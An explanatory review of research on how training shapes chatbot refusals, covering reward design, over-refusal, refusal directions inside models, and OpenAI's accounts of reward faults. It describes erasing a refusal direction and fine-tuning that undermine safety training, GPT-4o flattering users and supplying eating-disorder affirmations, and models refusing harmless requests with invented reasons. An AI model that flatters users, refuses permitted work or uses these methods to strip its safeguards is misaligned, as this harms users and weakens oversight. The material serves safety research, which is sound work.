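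When a user requests an explicit love scene between two adults, the reward depends on the category the developer has chosen for such requests. Under "comply", the weighted judgements favour a full scene and count against a refusal, while under "hard refusal" they favour a short apology and count against the scene. Neither the grader nor the fitting procedure can determine which category is right. If the developer leaves the category undefined, the classifier that labels the prompts assigns one, and similar requests could receive opposite rewards.

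A clear rule can also exclude a useful response. Under "hard refusal", the ideal answer is only an apology, so a mild version of the scene would lose points for the added content. OpenAI's next method changed this part of the reward.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says the company's earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful a prompt seemed. The wording of a request could therefore change the response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally phrased prompt in full and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5 withheld the details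 even when the prompt was neutral, but explained why and suggested safer sources of help.

The new training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples in which it reasons about the written rules and then chooses among a direct answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

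reward = helpfulness × safety

A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so it receives no reward however helpful it is. In the rule-based sum, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the penalty. The helpfulness model also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative, so a refusal that helps in this way can receive more reward than a bare apology.

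Multiplying the scores could change the outcome for the love scene when a rule forbids explicit detail. With invented scores for satisfaction and safety, an explicit scene might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare apology 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a mild scene 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the model starts with nine apologies for every mild scene and β = 0.1, the mild scene's lead of 0.5 would reduce apologies to about 6% at the optimum. Multiplying also has a weakness in borderline cases. A fully satisfying answer that breaks the rules slightly, with a safety score of 0.7, would earn 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, which is more than the mild scene earns.

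Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Each model answered each prompt four times. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the new reward.

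For a cleaner test, the team trained two smaller models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The two models' training differed in both the example answers and the reward, so this test does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

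The large gain on malicious prompts could come from more informative refusals, because the rating scale gives 1 point to an outright refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to a useful alternative. A model can gain one or two points this way without granting any more requests. The averages also leave out unsafe answers, some of which would have been rated very helpful, so the two models' scores cover different sets of answers. The study does not report a simple refusal rate.

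Human reviewers broadly confirmed the automated results. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison, which drew on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, and they applied their own views of safety instead of OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, and the helpfulness figures were 56% and 32%.

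GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes also tended to be less serious than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't measure the overall chance of a dangerous answer. In its post, OpenAI concludes that a safe-completion model is more conservative about risky detail even when it complies.

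There is less evidence on sexual requests. Only 9.4% of the 9,000 prompts fell into the erotic category, which the paper describes as harmful sexual content, and the human reviewers saw none of the erotic prompts. On malicious erotic prompts, the automated grader found GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3. The study did not test whether the method makes a chatbot more or less willing to write lawful erotica.

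### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Both of OpenAI's methods judge the final answer, but many newer models write out a chain of reasoning first. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspected that this reasoning often supports a decision the model would have made anyway. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models seldom explored a harmful course of action in their reasoning. When they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful.

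On harmful prompts, their training method rewards the model's reasoning for a higher harm score from OpenAI's moderation tool, up to a cap of 0.3, and its answer for a lower one. On harmless prompts, it rewards the response according to a helpfulness score. The model is meant to explore what a harmful reading of a request would involve and then return to a safe answer, which should help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

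The results depended on how Kim and Kumar assigned the reward. They first added the two scores and applied the total to the whole response. Answers soon became as safe as they could be, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful. The effect spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. When they then skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually went together in the starting model. Training worked as intended only when they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, each compared with the same part of other responses.

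The finished model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, and its weights are the average of those from four training runs. It scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. Models trained with the same data scored 0.892 when the reward covered only answer safety and 0.910 when it used the combined total. An earlier model with seven billion parameters scored 0.909. SEAR also gave safer answers when researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of prompts, its average safety score was 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety.

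The combined measure is a quadratic mean, which can give unbalanced models high scores. A model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless request would still score 0.71, although its F1 would be zero. A lead of 0.02 over the combined-total method is therefore modest evidence of a better balance. The approach also has a drawback for content that a developer must never produce, because a reward for harmful reasoning could encourage the model to write some of that content before it reaches the safe answer. Kim and Kumar suggest that other kinds of exploration might work better than following the most harmful path.

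### Explaining the problem without a stock refusal

Over-refusal can also begin during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward applies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 answers to harmful prompts, changing only the form of those 256 answers. When those answers contain only rationales, a model learns to tell someone who asks how to blow up a house that doing so is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it cannot help.

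The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower figures are better there. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look harmful, so higher figures are better.

| Safety answers used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
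| Refusal statement at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal statement alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Varied refusal statements, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Rationale alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the opening statement raised the share of XSTest requests answered from 39% to 71%. It also made the model somewhat less safe, raising the share of MaliciousInstruct requests answered from 2% to 6%. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with increases from 49% to 75% on XSTest and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. The versions with and without the opening statement performed about equally on prompts designed to get round safety training.

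The most surprising result is that starting every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as starting with a refusal statement, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to link that opening to superficial features of the prompt, such as a dangerous-sounding word. Varying the statement helped, but less than removing it.

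They tested the link with the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version of the training data, only the answers to prompts containing one chosen word began with a refusal statement. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to most other questions changed little. The result for "money" is less clear, because the share fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when any of the other words was. Each word had 50 test questions, and the smallest targeted effect, for "kill", was a difference of three questions. Still, the results are direct evidence for the kind of shortcut that could lead a chatbot to refuse a question about killing a Linux process.

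These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which favour the kind of stock apology that Kim and Kim recommend removing. OpenAI also used such apologies as examples in supervised fine-tuning, yet its rule-trained model answered 99.5% of the XSTest prompts it received. When the team left out its rule-generated examples, over-refusal increased. The results probably differ because OpenAI's training included many allowed requests close to the boundary and penalised refusals of them, while the 256 safety examples in the smaller experiment were all answers to harmful prompts. A stock apology may do little damage if the training data also show clearly where it does not belong. No experiment has yet varied the stock apologies and the allowed borderline requests together.

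### Limits of the tests

In all these studies, the people who developed the method also chose its tests. OpenAI's outside reviewers are a partial exception, but they compared only OpenAI's models, on prompts that OpenAI selected.

These studies often test models with measures similar to the ones used to reward them. The automated safety evaluation in the rule-based study uses the same propositions as the training. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this could repeat the same errors, so they added other classifiers and a human evaluation, though the human evaluators were team members. In the safe-completion study, both the reward and the helpfulness scale give credit for safe alternatives. Kim and Kumar used OpenAI's moderation tool both to reward safe answers and to measure safety when they inserted harmful reasoning. If such a tool wrongly flags a romantic scene as harmful, a model trained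 on its scores could learn to refuse the scene, and the test would count that refusal as a success.

Most of the tests also grade a single reply. Some prompts include earlier conversation, but the researchers did not follow a user moving from a love story to a more explicit scene over twenty messages. Bai and colleagues had already found that their ratings taught models little about replying well to harmful requests after the first turn. A model could pass every test described here and still comply with harmful requests, or start refusing harmless ones, later in a long conversation.

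## Measurements of refusal inside models

Kim and Kim could examine only the model's answers, which suggested that training can tie a refusal to a single word such as "shoot". When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also record what the model computes while it reads a request. They can then look for differences between its computations on requests it refuses and on those it answers.

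### From activations to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every request, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in total.

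To look for refusal in this space, researchers record activations at the same layer and token position for two sets of requests, then subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation on refused requests − average activation on answered requests

If the list had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for refused requests and (2, 2) for answered ones, the direction would be (3, 0), so only the first number separates the two sets. Differences between individual requests, such as their length, should mostly cancel out in the averages. Any systematic difference between the sets will remain, even if it has nothing to do with refusing.

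To find a direction in a model's activations that tracks refusal, some researchers compare harmful requests with harmless ones, which differ in content as well as in the response they get. Others, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), sort prompts by whether the model refused them. Either comparison shows only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers strengthen or erase it in the activations while the model runs and count the refusals again.

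### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single internal direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated candidate directions for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the most effective one. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 other harmful requests. Erasing the direction sharply reduced those refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

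One of the altered models, Gemma 7B, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers had caused this refusal, so the stated reason was made up. This is direct evidence that a chatbot's explanation for refusing can differ from the actual cause.

The size of the effect also depended on the system prompt. With the direction erased, Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt but only 23% when it had its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made much less difference for the Qwen models. Written instructions could evidently preserve some refusals even without the direction.

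### Several kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests. Chatbots also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 refusal categories in the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, two concern the model's abilities, two concern unclear requests, and one comes from XSTest, the test for over-refusal. Each direction came from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

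The team compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Categories compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| General safety and unqualified professional advice | 0.51 |
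| General safety and requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Fresh samples from any one category gave directions with a similarity of at least 0.97, so sampling error cannot explain the low figures. Subject matter probably doesn't explain them either, since every category covered many subjects. But a similarity of 0.5 is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions would score close to 0. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably raises their measured similarity.

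Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the models' activations. They used 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each model initially refused 50% of both. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones, and none made the model more selective. The directions did affect the reasons given for refusing. The one for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals citing the model's limited abilities in all 25 cases tested, while the one for inappropriate topics produced refusals citing safety or ethics in all 25.

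The paper's claim that the directions have nearly identical effects on refusal rates needs some qualification. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, leaving refusals at 50% of harmful requests and 47% of harmless ones. The high figures for Gemma also come from a strong intervention. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusals sooner than the others.

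To explain the overlap, the team used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. A small core of features appeared in all 11 categories. Others, such as features linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. By this explanation, each direction is a different mixture of shared and specialised features.

The two papers are largely compatible. A single direction can be enough to turn many refusals on or off even if the model has other ways of refusing. When Joad and colleagues erased one safety direction from Gemma, it stopped refusing the hate-speech requests in their test. It still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in each of the four categories about abilities and unclear requests. It had originally refused all of these requests.

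The evidence for a common core is less consistent. In another test, on a mixed set of requests, the directions from single categories reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, and the general safety direction reversed only 2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-total effect on hate speech. Directions built from a mixture of categories had much larger effects, but these depended heavily on the sample. In Qwen, directions built with the same mixing method reversed between 17% and 64% of refusals.

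Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages, and also found several. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found independent directions that each controlled refusal, and whole regions in which every direction did. Erasing the usual direction, the difference between averages, lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 3 to 8 points in all seven models listed, so this direction carries information about more than refusal.

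### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can refuse a request even when its activations represent the request as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, at the last token of the user's message and the last token of the formatting that follows it. Harmless requests that the model refused looked mostly like other harmless requests at the first token, but like refused requests at the second. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the reverse pattern.

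To check that the two signals were different, the team asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change a model's assessment, so that it said the request could cause harm. Strengthening the refusal direction made the model refuse without changing its assessment, so it still answered "No", which in this test was also the word for declining.

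This helps explain why refusals can follow surface wording. A word like "kill" could trigger the refusal signal even if the model has correctly represented the request as harmless. The form of a request can also trigger it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless prompts whose role-play or hypothetical framings resemble attempts to get round the rules. A request for a love scene told in character could resemble such an attempt.

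Joad and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They calculated one direction by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered. Its similarity to the direction for refused harmful requests was only about 0.10. This may be because the direction for harmful requests mostly reflects harm, which is absent from both sets of harmless requests. Repeated estimates of the direction for needless refusals were also less consistent, with a similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.92 for harmful requests, so needless refusals may have several causes.

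Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across types of risk. This need not contradict the 2026 paper, where the directions for the six safety and policy categories also had similarities between 0.51 and 0.92. Most of that paper's lowest figures came from comparing those categories with incomplete requests or requests beyond the model's abilities, which Zhao and colleagues did not study.

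### Training concentrated on the opening words

Other researchers have compared chat models with their base models to find where safety training changes an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

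The opening words of a refusal account for much of the models' safety. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the team gave the same base model the first words of a refusal to continue from, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Both base models had learned from ordinary text alone that an apology is rarely followed by what was requested.

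Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had made the models unlikely to start a harmful answer but had barely changed how they would continue one. Once an answer had begun harmfully, the chance of harmful content rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

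The reward helps explain this, since it applies only to answers that the model produces. A model that always opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so it cannot learn from the reward to stop partway through. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, because people rarely write examples that start by complying and then refuse. These studies used harmful instructions, not fiction, but a love scene that starts innocently would pose the same problem if it became explicit after the point where the model usually refuses.

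Two later papers attribute the pattern to how models learn to predict text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the rest of a refusal follows almost automatically from its opening, so training has little left to change after the first tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that in both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction.

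Some training methods reduce this concentration. Qi and colleagues trained a model on example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect further into the answer and often made the model harder to manipulate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from preference training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) used verifiable rewards to train models to reason about safety, and reports a change that lasts throughout their answers, with little change on general prompts. In both 2026 papers, the researchers were testing their own method.

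Even where training is shallow, a model's activations may still distinguish harmful from harmless text later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this separation became clearer as the answer went on. It was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn, and was much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself.

### Refusals weakened by later training

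Companies often adapt a chatbot for their own use by fine-tuning it further on examples of the task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless examples affects refusals. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass through standard datasets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 330 harmful instructions for harmfulness, from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the most harmful rating.

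| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The losses were uneven, with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected. A developer that checked only one or two categories after fine-tuning could therefore miss the damage. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, and the rate stayed far above its starting level.

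Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly test on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their average harmfulness scores afterwards were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper describes as a substantial increase. These averages are not comparable with the percentages from 2023. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on mathematics problems also substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. A method designed to preserve the structure of refusal in the activations prevented much of the loss.

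That result suggests that ordinary training disturbs the structures that the direction studies measure. The model may still recognise harm after such training. In audio models, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the ability to detect harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly places the damage in a mechanism near the model's output.

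Shallow safety training could be part of the reason fine-tuning weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed a model's predictions most at the start of an answer, and that limiting how much the predictions for those first tokens could change helped protect refusals. They think harmless data probably weakens refusals in the same way. However, researchers have not settled on one cause. The literature review in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also lists as possible causes the dependence of safety behaviour on a small share of the weights and the similarity of new data to the original safety data.

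Developers who train a chatbot for one task may unintentionally change how often it refuses other requests. For example, a model fine-tuned to write better dialogue might become more likely to produce an explicit scene, even if none of the new examples was sexual.

### Tracing a refusal to its training

Finding a refusal direction does not identify the reward that produced it. Arditi and colleagues found an effective direction in all five model families they tested, although three had learned to refuse through training on preferences and two through fine-tuning alone. Some of the structure behind refusal may even predate safety training. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models refuse to a substantial degree and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them.

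If a chatbot refuses to write a love scene, its activations might show a strong refusal signal and a weak harm signal. This could result from a reward model that scored apologies highly, or from training on a few hundred example answers with a stock opening. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ in a single reward, taking measurements throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the harm signal this way through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

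Most of the measurements also come from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where the directions might separate further. Outsiders cannot record the activations of a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret, so they depend largely on what its developer publishes about its training.

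## Developers' reports of rewards that went wrong

OpenAI has described three training faults in enough detail to connect a reward with the behaviour it produced. In 2019 a model began writing only sexually explicit text, in 2025 an update to ChatGPT flattered its users, and by 2026 several models were often mentioning goblins. None of these reports measures refusals, but they show how a reward can differ from what its designers intended and how long a company can take to notice.

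### A reversed reward sign

Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. For each passage, raters picked the most positive and happy of four possible continuations. The researchers told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was positive. Training on those choices should therefore have made explicit text rarer.

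While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the text that raters liked least earned the highest reward. The model quickly learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers write that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and training still kept the model close to natural language. They don't explain how the two reversals combined to have this effect.

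In a different run without the KL penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty normally prevents this kind of output.

Reversing the sign can have a large effect. Suppose, for example, that explicit text makes up 1% of the starting model's output and scores 4 points below everything else, with β = 0.5. With the correct sign, the formula for the optimum divides the odds of explicit text by e⁸, or about 2,981, which leaves roughly three explicit continuations in a million. With the sign reversed, the formula multiplies the odds by the same factor, raising them from 1:99 to about 30:1, so explicit text makes up about 97% of the output.

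If raters had disapproved only mildly, with a gap of 1 point, the same mistake would raise the share to just 7%. The more strongly a reward penalizes some kind of content, the more of it the model will produce if the sign is wrong. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because explicit prose is still ordinary English and the starting model already wrote some of it.

The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training finished. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post about the study, they call the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" and not gibberish. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production. Raters were well placed to do this because, in runs that collected ratings during training, their judgements typically came back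 about 30 minutes after the model produced the text. Neither account describes the repair, which presumably meant correcting the sign and training again.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI's next published fault was harder to recognise than the earlier one, in which every continuation was explicit. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it praised users and agreed with them more than the facts justified.

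The RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called "incredibly powerful". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Under OpenAI's example rules, a model should decline similar requests about self-harm with sympathy, so a reward for pleasing users could plausibly make a model comply more often when it should refuse. But these are single conversations, and OpenAI published no figures on whether the update changed how often the model refused.

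The following week, OpenAI explained the fault in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

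OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original reward scores a balanced answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that three changes each reduce this lead by 0.4. Any one or two of them leave the balanced answer ahead, so a company that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and with β = 0.1 the formula would then multiply its odds by about 7.

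The company calls this explanation an early assessment. It has not published the weights of its reward signals, or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed remains uncertain. The RLHF Book lecture suggests, as an intuition, that the new signal outweighed the others because reinforcement learning will always optimise the objective that is easiest to improve.

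In the first account, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but the second describes the ratings as an additional reward that came with this update. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the second account to mean that the company had used the ratings this way for the first time. In comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

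### Why the tests missed it

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. Its standard evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test was poorly suited to finding the fault because some of this feedback was the same kind that the new reward used.

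The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague warning against several favourable measurements. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

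By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fully fix the problem because it still had an earlier model.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (confident false statements), even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities.

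How warm a chatbot should be remained in dispute after the tone correction. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users complained in August 2025 that the new GPT-5 lacked the manner they had become attached to in GPT-4o. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users. That October, Altman announced that a coming version of ChatGPT could have a personality more like the one people had liked in GPT-4o.

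### The goblin habit

Training for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities caused the next fault. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for repeated verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the words became even more common after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

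The first clue was an option called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked ChatGPT to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt probably accounts for part of this difference, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. So OpenAI also examined the rewards, using its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

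This percentage is a share of datasets, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the word from that of the text around it, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. OpenAI could have tested this more directly by deleting the mention of the creature from each answer and scoring the rest again, as Wang and colleagues did with headings and lists.

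### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions also increased without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This similar growth is compatible with mentions being heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.05% of other answers, both rates would have increased fivefold, but Nerdy answers would still be 100 times as likely to contain one. The increase could have spread because the model uses the same weights under every prompt.

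The habit may have spread further because developers often reuse answers from one round of training as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model trained on them mentions goblins more often, and its answers may become further examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

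GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This is consistent with the reused examples having an effect. But OpenAI doesn't report a training run that removed only those examples, so the relative importance of the shared weights and the reused data is unknown.

Researchers outside the company have since reproduced some of this spread in small open models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then counted goblin mentions under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the mentions spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, they stayed mostly under the prompt used in training.

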